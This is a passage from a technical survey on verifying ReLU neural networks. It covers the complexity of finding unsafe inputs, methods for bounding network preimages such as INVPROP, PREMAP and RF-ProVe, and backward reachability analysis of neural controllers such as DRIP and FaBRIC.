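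The other half of the proof turns the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a network. Solving the puzzle means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause is true, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the values of a clause's three terms, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-c)$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if they are all 0. The network adds up these results for all the clauses, and its output counts as unsafe if the total equals the number of clauses.

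The inputs must also be limited to two values, for true and false, instead of ranging over the real numbers. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in this part of the 2017 proof too. One exact way to limit them is to use the pair of ReLUs from the triangle example to compute $|x - \tfrac12|$, which equals $\tfrac12$ only when $x$ is 0 or 1. An unsafe input then exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

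Counting the unsafe inputs is harder still. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, round the inputs to a fixed number of digits so that there are finitely many, and prove that counting the unsafe ones is #P-complete. Problems in #P involve counting the solutions to an NP problem rather than deciding whether one exists. The proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a verification problem with exactly one unsafe input for each solution of the formula, so the two counts are equal. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) extends the result to listing all the safe inputs. Counting safe inputs is the same problem with the output condition reversed, and a complete, exact list would give the count, so producing that list is #P-hard.

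Marzari and colleagues also give an exact counting procedure that uses an ordinary yes-or-no verifier. It checks whether a region contains any unsafe input, and then whether it contains any safe one. If the region contains both, the procedure cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. On a toy network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimal places, it finds that 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs are unsafe. The regions are boxes, so wherever the edge of the unsafe set is slanted, as in the triangle example, the procedure has to keep cutting until it reaches the rounding limit. Marzari and colleagues say the procedure is intractable for even moderately large networks.

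These results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. They rule out a method that is exact, fast and applicable to every ReLU network, unless a great many other problems are also easy. Practical methods give up exactness and compute outer or inner approximations of the set.

### Bounding the network with straight lines

Suppose that over some region of inputs, a neuron's $z$ is known to lie between $l$ and $u$. If $u \le 0$ the neuron is always off, and if $l \ge 0$ it is always on, so in either case it is linear. The trouble comes from unstable neurons, which can be either. A linear relaxation encloses an unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

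$$\alpha z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line goes through the origin with a slope $\alpha$ that the analyst can choose between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, gives linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output. If failure means an output of at least 0.5, the inputs where the upper bound is at least 0.5 form an outer set, and the inputs where the lower bound is at least 0.5 form an inner set.

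In the triangle example, $z = x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −1 to 1. The upper lines for the two neurons are $(1+z)/2$ and $(1-z)/2$, which add up to 1 everywhere. The relaxation therefore gives only the bound $f \le 1$, and the outer set is the whole square. The lower function is $(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)z$. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, this equals $x_1 - x_2$, and the inner set is exactly one of the triangles. Swapping the slopes gives the other triangle, and equal slopes give an empty set. No choice of slopes gives both triangles, because the inner set is always a single polytope.

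Better lines would not solve the problem for the outer set either. A convex set that contains both triangles must contain every line segment between them, and one of these passes through the centre of the square, where $f$ is zero. The smallest such set is the square with two corners cut off, with an area of 0.75, three times the true area. The smallest box around the triangles is the whole square, with an area of 1.

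Cutting the square along the diagonal, into $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 < x_2$, makes both neurons stable on each side. The relaxation is then exact, and the union of the two results is the true set. Cuts parallel to the axes work less well. If the square is divided into quadrants, the relaxation is exact in the two that contain the triangles, but its upper bound in the other two is exactly 0.5, so it can't exclude them. The outer set still has an area of 0.75, and removing the excess takes two more cuts.

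### INVPROP: using the output to tighten the bounds

Relaxations are tight when $l$ and $u$ are close together. Verifiers that check small changes to a single image can get close bounds because the range of inputs is narrow. A search for all unsafe inputs has to start with the entire input range, which makes the bounds inside the network almost useless. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) introduces INVPROP, an algorithm that also uses the failure set at the output to tighten these bounds. It only has to cover inputs that lead to the failure set, so it can discard any values inside the network that are incompatible with a failure.

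Without its second neuron, the example network is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $z = x_1 - x_2$, and only one triangle is unsafe. Over the whole square, the upper line is $(1+z)/2$, which reaches 0.5 when $z \ge 0$, so the first outer set is half the square. Every unsafe input therefore has $z \ge 0$, and the lower bound $l$ can rise from −1 to 0. This makes the neuron stable and the relaxation exact, so the second round gives $z \ge 0.5$, which is the true triangle. The outer set's area has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125 without any splitting.

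For a general network, INVPROP builds the outer set as a polytope that encloses the unsafe inputs. Each flat cut comes from minimizing $c^\top x$ over all unsafe inputs for some direction $c$, since any input with a smaller value of $c^\top x$ is safe. Finding the exact minimum would give the tightest cut in that direction, but this requires integer variables for the neurons' on and off states and is NP-hard. A lower bound on the minimum is enough because it only moves the cut outward, so the polytope still contains every unsafe input.

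INVPROP gets that bound through Lagrangian duality, which replaces a constraint by a penalty. Write the failure set as $Hf(x) + d \le 0$. For any list of multipliers $\gamma \ge 0$,

$$\min_{x}\ \big[\,c^\top x + \gamma^\top (Hf(x)+d)\,\big]\ \le\ \min_{x\ \text{unsafe}} c^\top x .$$

The inequality holds because the added term is zero or negative at every unsafe input. On the left, $x$ ranges over all permitted inputs, with no constraint on the output. Relaxing the network then gives an explicit formula for a lower bound, which INVPROP raises by gradient ascent on $\gamma$ and the slopes $\alpha$. Any permitted values of $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ give a valid cut, so the outer set is sound even if the search stops early. With $\gamma = 0$, the method reduces to ordinary bound propagation.

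The same formula bounds each neuron inside the network. Since a tighter bound in one layer can improve the bounds in all the others, INVPROP goes through the layers repeatedly. On the control task described next, this shrank the outer set by about four orders of magnitude.

In that task, a point moves along a line, and its state is its position and speed. A small neural controller sets its acceleration, and the failure set is a small rectangle of positions and speeds. Kotha and colleagues chained ten copies of the controller and the dynamics into a single 21-layer network, so that the rectangle's preimage contains the states that are in the rectangle ten steps later. They bounded this preimage with 40 cuts, which gave an outer set with 1.46 times its true volume, compared with 4,021 times for ReBreach-LP, the earlier method by Rober and colleagues. INVPROP took 18 seconds and ReBreach-LP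 took 43. The outer set is proven to contain the true preimage, but the volume ratio is an estimate because both volumes come from a million random samples.

With only two state variables, a ratio of 1.46 means the outer set is about 21% too wide in each direction. Another test used a six-dimensional quadrotor model and bounded only the three position coordinates, with a box. This box was 257 times smaller than the best box from the earlier method, and the computation was about three times as fast.

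The largest network connected with INVPROP has 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs, and detects objects in colour images of 52 by 52 pixels. For each test image, a verifier has to prove that no small change to the image can make the detection wrong. INVPROP helps by restricting the search to inputs that would give a wrong detection, and the proof succeeds if no such inputs remain. In this test, INVPROP bounds the network's output near one image but doesn't compute the shape of any unsafe set.

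Of 464 such cases, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 348 in under four seconds each without any tightening, so worst-case hardness did not matter much for those. It proved 48 of the remaining 116 within the five-minute limit. Adding INVPROP to the last two intermediate layers proved six more and made almost every case faster.

A tight outer set over all 8,112 inputs would be much harder to compute. A box that is 1% too wide in each dimension has about $10^{35}$ times the correct volume. Kotha and colleagues expect their method to work best with boxes in high dimensions and less well with rounder shapes. They also note that refining every layer takes time proportional to the square of the network's depth.

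Better bounds also can't overcome the limit on convex sets. Another experiment used a classifier trained on two separate clusters of points, with an additional output for "neither", and bounded the inputs that it confidently assigns to a cluster. Solving the integer problems exactly took 26 minutes and gave a convex set with 1.47 times the true volume. INVPROP took under four seconds and gave a set with 4.39 times the true volume. After the input square was cut into quadrants, INVPROP reached 1.14 times in 12 seconds. This is closer to the true volume than the exact convex set because a union of four pieces doesn't have to be convex.

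### PREMAP: splitting where the error is largest

PREMAP relies mainly on splitting the input region. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) introduced it for inner sets, and the 2024 version also computes outer sets. The method starts with a box of inputs and relaxes the network over it to get one polytope. It then uses random samples to estimate how much the polytope's volume differs from the true volume. It picks the region with the largest difference, splits it in two, computes a new polytope for each half, and repeats. The union of the polytopes is sound at every stage, so the analyst can stop at any time and keep the current result.

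PREMAP chooses the slopes $\alpha$ to improve the volume of the polytope, whereas most verifiers choose them to improve the worst-case output. In the triangle example, this would favour the slopes that capture a whole triangle over the equal slopes that capture nothing. The number of samples inside a polytope changes in jumps, so gradient methods can't use it. PREMAP replaces this count with a smooth score for how far inside or outside the polytope each sample is.

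PREMAP can split either input variables or neurons. Halving the range of an input variable is simple and works well when there are few variables, but halving the range of each of 784 pixels would make about $10^{236}$ pieces. Splitting a neuron separates the inputs that turn it on from those that turn it off, which removes that neuron's relaxation error on both sides, as the diagonal cut did for the triangles. For a neuron deep in the network, the boundary between on and off is usually bent, so PREMAP cuts along a flat approximation of it to keep the pieces polytopes.

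Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the parking network over the four lots. The table gives averages, with volumes relative to the true preimage.

| Method | Type of set | Polytopes | Time | Relative volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | exact | 13 | 3,175 s | 1 |
| INVPROP | outer | – | 0.8 s | 1.06 |
| PREMAP | outer | 4 | 1.1 s | 1.08 |
| PREMAP | inner | 4 | 1.1 s | 0.95 |

INVPROP is slightly better here because it uses the output constraint to tighten the bounds inside the network. On larger controllers, PREMAP's choice of splits mattered more. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons that steers an aircraft into formation, PREMAP produced an outer set with 1.23 times the true volume in 9 seconds. An updated INVPROP's outer set still had 1.88 times the true volume after six minutes. Inner sets usually take more computation than outer ones. On a wider range of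 inputs for the same controller, an inner set covering 75% of the true set took 677 polytopes and almost ten minutes, while an outer set 24% too large took 43 polytopes and 42 seconds.

In the image experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a network that classifies handwritten digits and has six layers of 100 neurons. They computed inner sets of the correctly classified (safe) inputs near a given image. These sets are useful for a safety argument because every input in them is proven safe, so removing such a set from the region around the image leaves an outer set of the unsafe inputs.

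When every pixel could change by up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, two polytopes covered the whole safe set, based on sampling. At 0.09, PREMAP needed 563 polytopes and six minutes to cover 75%. It applied Lagrange multipliers to the neuron splits so that each split also tightened the bounds elsewhere in the network. Without the multipliers, it covered only 17%. When the pixels in a patch could take any value, PREMAP covered the whole safe set for a 3 by 3 patch in the centre, but only 43% for a 4 by 4 patch.

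Proving part of a region safe can be useful when a verifier can't reach a verdict on the whole region. When each pixel could change by 0.04, α,β-CROWN ran for more than four minutes without proving either that the whole region was safe or that it contained an unsafe input. In three seconds, PREMAP produced two polytopes of inputs proven safe, which covered an estimated 100% of the region. That estimate comes from random samples, which could easily miss a thin sliver of unsafe inputs between the polytopes and the edge of the region.

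### Faster splitting

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* by Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) introduces PREMAP2, an improved version of PREMAP. The original chooses the neuron whose split divides the samples most evenly, which doesn't measure how much the split will improve the bounds. PREMAP2 favours neurons where the relaxation is loosest. It also uses each split to tighten the bounds in earlier layers as well as later ones, draws new samples when a region has too few left, and skips expensive calculations on branches that the samples show to be unimportant. When Björklund and colleagues switched off these improvements one at a time, they found that the new way of choosing neurons mattered most. They also added confidence intervals for the volumes, which the original reported as plain estimates.

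On a controller that balances a pole on a cart, the original covered 27% of the true set in ten minutes, while PREMAP2 covered 78% in 21 seconds. This comparison overstates the gain, because both versions had to split neurons, and the original does better on small control problems when it splits inputs. On the formation-flying controller, PREMAP2 covered 47% in ten minutes by splitting neurons, whereas in earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues the original covered 75% in about three minutes by splitting inputs.

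The gains on images are more convincing, since splitting inputs is impractical there. Björklund and colleagues placed patches of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels on photographs of traffic signs and aimed to cover 90% of the safe patches. On a convolutional network, the usual design for images, PREMAP2 reached the target within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for the original. The network's first layer alone has 28,800 activations, but even the largest patch has only 108 numbers that can vary, three colour values for each of 36 pixels. The rest of the photograph stays fixed, so each result applies to only one patch position on one photograph.

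### RF-ProVe: confidence instead of certainty

All these methods have to prove something about every point in a region, which limits the size of the networks they can handle. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. Its method, RF-ProVe, only needs to run the network on chosen inputs. It labels random inputs by whether their outputs are in the target set, then trains decision trees on the labels. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps as candidates the boxes whose sampled inputs all have outputs in the target set.

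A box may look pure only because few samples landed in it, so RF-ProVe draws $n$ new random inputs from the box and rejects it if any of them misses the target. If less than a fraction $R$ of the box's volume is in the true set, the chance that all $n$ samples hit the target is below $R^n$. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk $\delta$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

For 99% purity and a 1% risk, 459 samples are enough. The method is attractive because this number doesn't depend on how many inputs or neurons the network has. However, the 1% risk applies to a single box. To keep the total risk at 1% across 1,000 candidate boxes, one could divide it equally among them, which would require 1,146 samples per box.

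RF-ProVe accepts a box without drawing new samples if the box already contains $n$ of the training samples. This shortcut seems weaker than the rest. The tree formed the box around those samples because they were all in the target set, so they are not an independent test of the box.

The final union of boxes may include up to 1% of wrong inputs, even when the method works as intended, and may leave out part of the true set, so it is neither an inner set nor an outer set. Marzari and colleagues give a separate probabilistic guarantee for how much of the true set the boxes cover. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how the inputs arise. If they are random and spread evenly over the box, up to about one in a hundred will be wrong, but someone searching for a failure may find a small unsafe region inside a box labelled safe.

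### Choosing a network that is easy to invert

Another way around the hardness results is to use a different kind of network. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, propose a predictor called TRIO, which has the form

$$F(x) = \min_{r}\ \big[\,\beta_r + \phi_r(d_r(x))\,\big].$$

Each component $r$ has a centre, and $d_r(x)$ is the distance from that centre, stretched by different amounts in different directions. The function $\phi_r$ starts at zero and always increases with distance, but may otherwise be as complicated as a neural network. Suppose outputs of at most $g$ are unsafe. The minimum over the components is at most $g$ exactly when at least one component is, and component $r$ is at most $g$ where $d_r(x) \le \phi_r^{-1}(g - \beta_r)$. The preimage of the unsafe outputs is therefore a union of ellipsoids, at most one per component, and finding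 it takes one simple calculation per component.

Hess and Feuerriegel prove that predictors of this form can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired, with the predictor's preimage being an outer set of the true one. They do not prove that training will find such a predictor or that it will be small. The exactness also applies only to TRIO's own preimage. An engineer could train TRIO to imitate an existing ReLU network, but would then need a proof that the two never differ by more than some $\varepsilon$. With that proof, the inputs where $F(x) \le g + \varepsilon$ would be a sound outer set for the original network, but proving that bound still requires verifying the ReLU network.

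## Stepping backward through a neural controller

When a network steers a vehicle, it outputs an action that may lead to a crash many steps later. To find the backward reachable set, an analyst has to work back through the network and the vehicle's dynamics together, once for every step.

### One step back

Rober and colleagues' algorithm for stepping backward through a neural controller needs only the ordinary forward tools that bound a network's output over a given region of inputs, so it never runs the network backward.

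Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and must never come within 1 m of it. The failure set is $0 \le d \le 1$, where $d$ is the distance in metres. In each step the robot can move between 0 and 3 m towards the wall, and a network with a single ReLU chooses how far:

$$\pi(d) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d-2).$$

From beyond 2 m, the robot covers half the remaining distance to the 2 m mark. Closer than that, it stays where it is. It never enters the failure set from outside, so the true backward reachable set is $0 \le d \le 1$ for any number of steps. The algorithm approximates that set as follows:

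1. Ignore the network, and find every state from which some permitted move reaches the failure set. The longest move is 3 m, so this region is $0 \le d \le 4$.
2. Relax the network over that region. The ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, and the upper line of the linear relaxation gives $\pi(d) \le d/4$.
3. Keep only the states from which some move within the relaxed bounds reaches the failure set. The robot ends the step at $0.75d$ or farther from the wall, so $d$ can be at most 1.33.

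The resulting outer set is sound but extends 0.33 m too far. The region from the first step, called the backreachable set, limits the area the relaxation has to cover. The backreachable set doesn't depend on the network, so Everett and colleagues recommend using it alone when the controller is a black box or doesn't exist yet.

With several state variables, the regions in steps 1 and 3 become boxes. If the dynamics are linear, finding each side of a box takes one linear program, so each state variable needs two.

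### How the excess grows

The simplest way to go back another step is to use the new outer set as the target and repeat the procedure. In the example, the robot now has to reach 1.33 m instead of 1 m, so the backreachable set grows to 4.33 m and the relaxation over it gets looser. The next outer set extends to 1.82 m, and the three after that to 2.58, 3.80 and 5.87 m. After five steps, the outer set extends almost six times as far as the true set, whose boundary hasn't moved.

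Boxes add a second kind of error, which appears only in two or more dimensions. Suppose each step rotates every state by 45 degrees around the origin, and the failure set is an upright square with an area of 1. One step back, the true set is a diamond with the same area, but the smallest upright box around it has an area of 2. If each further step back starts from the previous box, the area doubles every time and reaches 32 after five steps. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect.

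A symbolic calculation avoids most of this error by drawing a box only at the end. It combines the constraints for all five steps and finds the first states that satisfy them. In the rotation example, the box has an area of 2 instead of 32. However, this method requires solving a larger optimisation problem at every step. The step-by-step version is called concrete, and a hybrid takes several concrete steps followed by a symbolic one.

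*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) compared three versions on a point that moves along a line under the control of a ten-neuron network. Five steps back, the concrete version, BReach-LP, gave a box with 25.5 times the area of the tightest possible one. ReBReach-LP goes over those boxes a second time and requires each state to have a whole path to the target, which reduced the ratio to 4.0. HyBReach-LP imposes the path requirement during the first pass and reached a ratio of 5.7 in 0.84 seconds, about the same time as BReach-LP and a little over half that of ReBReach-LP.

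The symbolic versions still have the relaxation error, which can become severe over a longer horizon. That is why ReBReach-LP did much worse than INVPROP on the similar ten-step task in the previous section.

### Cutting the region into cells

One remedy is to divide the backreachable set into cells and relax the network separately over each. Dividing it evenly soon takes a lot of computation. For a linear model of a quadrotor with six state variables, Rober and colleagues had to divide each variable's range into five parts to prove that the quadrotor avoids an obstacle. This produced 15,625 cells, and the calculation took 3,796 seconds. Reusing the set-up of the linear programs and skipping those that could not change the answer reduced the time to 1,365 seconds.

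Most of the cells were in places that didn't matter. Rober and colleagues therefore first simulated random states to see roughly where the true set lay, then repeatedly split the cell that stuck out farthest from it. With at most 750 cells, the same proof took 28 seconds. The random states only affect which cells are split, so the outer set is sound even if those states are misleading.

The quadrotor's first outer set lay entirely inside the failure set. Every state that can reach the failure set in one step is therefore already in it, so no path of any length can enter from outside. In this test, however, the failure set contained the obstacle's positions only at speeds of up to 1 along each axis, so the proof doesn't rule out faster collisions.

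### DRIP: relaxing again over the smaller set

The main problem is that the backreachable set is far too large to begin with, and cutting it up doesn't change that. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) uses each outer set as the region for another relaxation of the same step. In the wall example, the first pass shows that any dangerous state has $d \le 1.33$. Over that smaller region the ReLU is always off, so the robot doesn't move and the second pass gives exactly $0 \le d \le 1$. The next step back then starts from the true set, so the outer set doesn't grow to 5.87 m.

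A state that leads to failure must lie in all the outer sets found so far, so every pass is sound and the passes can stop at any time.

DRIP also replaces boxes with polytopes. If the target is $Ax \le b$, the relaxation of the whole closed loop gives a matrix $M$ and a vector $n$ such that

$$Mx_t + n \ \le\ A x_{t+1}.$$

Any state that reaches the target in one step must therefore satisfy $Mx_t + n \le b$. These inequalities define a polytope, so there is no need to solve a linear program for each side. The target's faces determine which way the new faces point, so a slanted set can have a slanted outer set.

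On the ten-neuron controller, DRIP's error five steps back was 371 times lower than BReach-LP's, with a similar run time of about 0.3 seconds. Refining with boxes alone stopped helping after five passes. Using polytopes made the first three sets nearly perfect, and also relaxing the network over polytopes tightened the last two.

The number of faces could become a problem over long horizons, because its upper bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. Each pass can add as many faces as the target has, and the resulting polytope is the next step's target. With two state variables and five passes per step, the limit is 24 faces after one step, 124 after two and 15,624 after five. The 0.3-second run shows that this worst case need not occur. In higher dimensions, listing a polytope's corners can also take a very long time, so Everett and colleagues offer a variant that relaxes over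 boxes instead.

They also used DRIP on a simulated ground robot that steers around a square obstacle. After 15 passes on each of four cells, the one-step outer set lay inside the obstacle, so no start outside the obstacle ever leads to a state inside it. The guarantee applies only at the time steps. The robot can move up to 1 unit along each axis per step, and the obstacle is 2 units wide, so its path could still cut across a corner between steps.

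### When the dynamics are curved

These versions work only for linear dynamics, which rules out most vehicles that turn. For nonlinear systems, Rober and colleagues enclose each curved function in the dynamics between upper and lower bounds made of straight pieces. They then solve mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These variables can encode whether each ReLU is on or off, so the network needs no relaxation. The remaining error comes from the enclosures and the boxes. However, the programs can take exponentially longer to solve as the number of 0-or-1 variables grows.

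A test of this method, BReach-MILP, revealed a flaw in the controller, a neural network that chose a robot's speed and heading as the robot approached an obstacle from the left. The computed sets proved that the intended starting positions were safe, but they also extended to the right of the obstacle, where the controller should have been driving the robot away to safety.

The cause was how the designers represented angles. Headings ran from 0 to $2\pi$, and both ends of that range mean "go right". The network had learned to output a heading near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near $2\pi$ just below it. But a ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it has to output $\pi$, which means "go left", straight into the obstacle. This happens in a thin strip that random tests could easily miss. Rober and colleagues point out that with angles from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, the same fault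 would have appeared on the left, among the robot's starting states.

### FaBRIC: tighter outer sets

FaBRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification), which Akinwande and colleagues published in March 2026, has the most extensive results for nonlinear systems. Its outer-set algorithm, DRiPy, extends DRIP's refinement to nonlinear dynamics. It starts with the operating domain, meaning every state the system should ever occupy, and finds a box around the states that can reach the target. That box becomes the new domain, and the process repeats until it has run ten times or the volume shrinks by less than about 1%. Unlike the earlier methods, DRiPy doesn't need limits on the controller's actions in advance.

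Akinwande and colleagues tested it on three systems:

- TORA, a cart with an actuator, has four state variables, and its controllers have three hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons.
- The unicycle, a simple model of a car, has four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Its controllers have one hidden layer of 250 to 1,000 neurons.
- The attitude benchmark, a rotating aircraft, has six state variables, and its controllers have three hidden layers of 32 to 128 neurons.

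In each case they went back five steps symbolically, which covers one second for the unicycle and half a second for the others. They compared their method with HyBReach-MILP, the hybrid form of Rober and colleagues' nonlinear method.

On TORA, HyBReach-MILP was the fastest, at just over a second, and its sets were slightly tighter than DRiPy's unrefined sets. Refinement raised DRiPy's time to between 5 and 7 seconds and made its sets about 3.5 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's. The refined sets were over 40 times smaller on the unicycle benchmark and over 2,900 times smaller on the attitude benchmark, and DRiPy also took less time on both.

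Those ratios depend heavily on how loose the older sets were. HyBReach-MILP often hit the 15-minute limit on each solver call. A solver that runs out of time still returns a valid bound, so the set is sound but looser than it could be with more time. On the attitude benchmark, HyBReach-MILP also needed a coarser approximation of the dynamics to finish at all. Its outer set fills about 63% of the operating domain by volume, so it rules out only about 37%.

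The refined set is much more useful because it fills only about 0.02% of that domain. It still has about 290,000 times the volume of the failure set, equivalent to being roughly eight times as wide in each of the six dimensions. Nobody knows how much of that volume is excess, because the true set half a second earlier may also be much larger than the failure set.

All these sets cover only states inside the operating domain. For the unicycle model, the published domain stops at a speed of 1, but the car starts at about 1.5. Unless one of those numbers is a misprint, the backward sets alone can't show that the starting states are safe.

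### Inner sets for goals

Proving that a vehicle will also reach its goal requires an inner set, which contains only states guaranteed to get there. Akinwande and colleagues look for one inside the goal's outer set. They propose a box, compute an outer set of everywhere the system could go from it, and accept the box if that whole set lies in the goal. This forward check certifies the box regardless of how it was found.

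Three methods generate candidate boxes. SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre until it passes the check. CRISP runs the check on many sample points and fits the largest box it can among the points that pass. CLEAN takes the largest box that contains no failing points. It suits sets with holes but requires integer variables.

The main alternative is BURNS, an earlier tool by Sidrane and Tumova. On TORA, it took about four times as long as CRISP and found inner sets 1.2 to 1.7 times as large, but without the forward check. On the unicycle, it found no set with a volume above zero, while CRISP took two to three minutes and CLEAN about one. On the attitude benchmark, BURNS found no usable set even with 50 million samples, which is only about 19 points per axis in six dimensions. CRISP found one in about an hour and a half, and SHARP took five hours to find a smaller one.

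The certified sets are small. On the attitude benchmark, where the goal is a box with a volume of 1, CRISP's inner set has a volume of about 0.0007. The inner sets lead to the goal, while the outer sets lead to the failure set, which is a different region, so the difference between 0.0007 and the outer set's volume of 125 does not measure uncertainty about one set.

The two also differ in how they treat disturbances, as the first section explained, and are easy to confuse. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), an earlier outline of the same project, defines only the must-reach set and applies it to failures as well as goals. Under that definition, a starting state would count as safe if some disturbances caused a crash and others didn't. The error was in the definition, since the proposed calculation did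 enclose the may-reach set. The March paper defines both sets.

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) does bound a single set from both inside and outside. It replaces the ReLU with a polynomial whose coefficients directly bound its value. The method computes the inner and outer sets from linear bounds on the network's output, as in the previous section, and then splits the inputs or neurons where splitting should narrow the gap between the two sets most. It also avoids keeping a single box per step, which Albool and Shoukry criticise in the work of Rober and colleagues.

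Albool and Shoukry applied it to a controller for the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, by merging the controller and a linear approximation of the robot into one polynomial network. The inner and outer sets are certified for that merged network, but they could only test by experiment how well the sets match the actual simulator.

### Joining the two directions

FaBRIC proves that a system avoids failure by stepping forward for most of the horizon and backward for the rest, as the first section described. To prove that the system reaches its goal, FaBRIC takes the backward steps from the goal instead. If the forward outer set lies inside the backward inner set at the time step where they meet, every starting state reaches the goal.

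FaBRIC helped most on the unicycle. Akinwande and colleagues split its 50-step horizon into 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps. Forward analysis alone took 19 to 49 minutes, while FaBRIC took 4 to 7 minutes for each property, making it up to seven times faster. But a single forward run proves both properties, and FaBRIC needs a separate backward run for each. When its two times are added together, FaBRIC is two to four times faster.

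On TORA, forward analysis took only two or three seconds, so the extra work made FaBRIC three to five times slower. In the attitude tests, with 8 steps forward and 2 backward, FaBRIC proved avoidance about 1.7 times faster than forward analysis but took 20% to 50% longer to prove that the aircraft reaches its goal, because finding an inner set requires many forward checks. Proving both took about twice as long as one forward run. Akinwande and colleagues chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand, and a better one might change these figures.

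### Tightness, time, dimension and horizon

The table collects the outer-set results. The times were measured on different computers, so only large differences between the studies mean much. For the nonlinear systems, the last column gives the share of the operating domain that the outer set fills.

| Method | System | State variables | Steps back | Time | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | point on a line (linear) | 2 | 5 | 0.9 s | 25.5 times the tightest box |
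| ReBReach-LP | same | 2 | 5 | 1.4 s | 4.0 times the tightest box |
| DRIP | same | 2 | 5 | 0.3 s | error 371 times lower than BReach-LP |
| HyBReach-LP, guided cuts | quadrotor (linear) | 6 | 6 | 28 s | first set inside the failure set |
| HyBReach-MILP | unicycle | 4 | 5 | 79–92 min | about 25% |
| DRiPy, unrefined | unicycle | 4 | 5 | 1–2 min | 2% |
| DRiPy, refined | unicycle | 4 | 5 | 2–32 min | 0.6% |
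| HyBReach-MILP | attitude | 6 | 5 | 31–38 min | 63% |
| DRiPy, unrefined | attitude | 6 | 5 | 1–2 min | 4% |
| DRiPy, refined | attitude | 6 | 5 | 10–19 min | 0.02% |

The number of state variables only partly explains the run time. The linear quadrotor has six and took 28 seconds, while the unicycle has four and took minutes. Nonlinear dynamics and exact encodings of the network account for much of the difference. A tighter set doesn't always take longer to compute. DRIP produces tighter sets than BReach-LP in less time, and refined DRiPy does the same compared with HyBReach-MILP on the two harder systems. Within DRiPy, though, refinement on the attitude benchmark took four to fifteen times as long and made the set about 200 times smaller.

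Most of these calculations go back only five steps, and a symbolic calculation has to include another copy of the network and the dynamics for each additional step.

### Controllers with memory

All the controllers so far choose an action from the current state alone. A recurrent network also keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step, so its action can depend on what happened earlier. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact backward reachable sets for such controllers when all the activations are ReLUs.

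They describe sets as hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope has a centre $c$ and two groups of direction vectors, the columns of $G^c$ and $G^b$, and contains the points

$$c + G^c \xi^c + G^b \xi^b.$$

Each entry of $\xi^c$ can take any value from −1 to 1, while each entry of $\xi^b$ must be exactly −1 or 1. Linear equations may relate the entries to each other. Fixing the entries of $\xi^b$ leaves one convex polytope, so a set with $k$ of these binary entries can be a union of up to $2^k$ polytopes.

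Zhang and Xu avoid inverting the network by building the set of all pairs $(x_1, x_t)$, where $x_1$ is a starting state and $x_t$ is the state it leads to at step $t$. The backward reachable set contains every $x_1$ whose $x_t$ is in the target. The same pairs give the forward reachable set, which contains every $x_t$ whose $x_1$ is in a chosen set of starting states.

Each undecided ReLU (called an unstable neuron in the previous section) adds one binary entry, four continuous entries and three equations to the description of the set. The network runs again at every step, so the same neuron can add these many times. The description grows linearly with the number of undecided ReLUs, counted over all steps, but the number of polytopes the set may contain doubles with each one.

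An analyst can limit this growth by setting a budget of binary entries. If a ReLU's input lies between $\alpha < 0$ and $\beta > 0$, replacing its graph with the triangle around it adds an area of $-\alpha\beta/2$. Zhang and Xu keep the ReLUs with the largest triangles exact and relax the others. The resulting outer set shrinks or stays the same as the budget rises, and becomes exact when the budget covers every undecided ReLU.

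The paper's main example has two carts joined by springs and dampers, with four state variables. One small recurrent network imitates the carts and another imitates their controller, with 12 memory units in total. From the chosen starting states, there were 3 undecided ReLUs at the second time step and 9 by the fifth, which allows up to 512 polytopes. The sets are exact for the two networks, but the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the network that imitates the carts.

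Zhang and Xu generally prefer the forward direction for proving safety. The pairs have to start from some region, and a small set of starting states leaves fewer ReLUs undecided than the whole domain does. In the cart example, they computed the backward set only within the starting states. They find the backward set more useful after a proof has failed, because it identifies every starting state that leads to the unsafe region. Running the network forward from those states then gives the complete unsafe paths.

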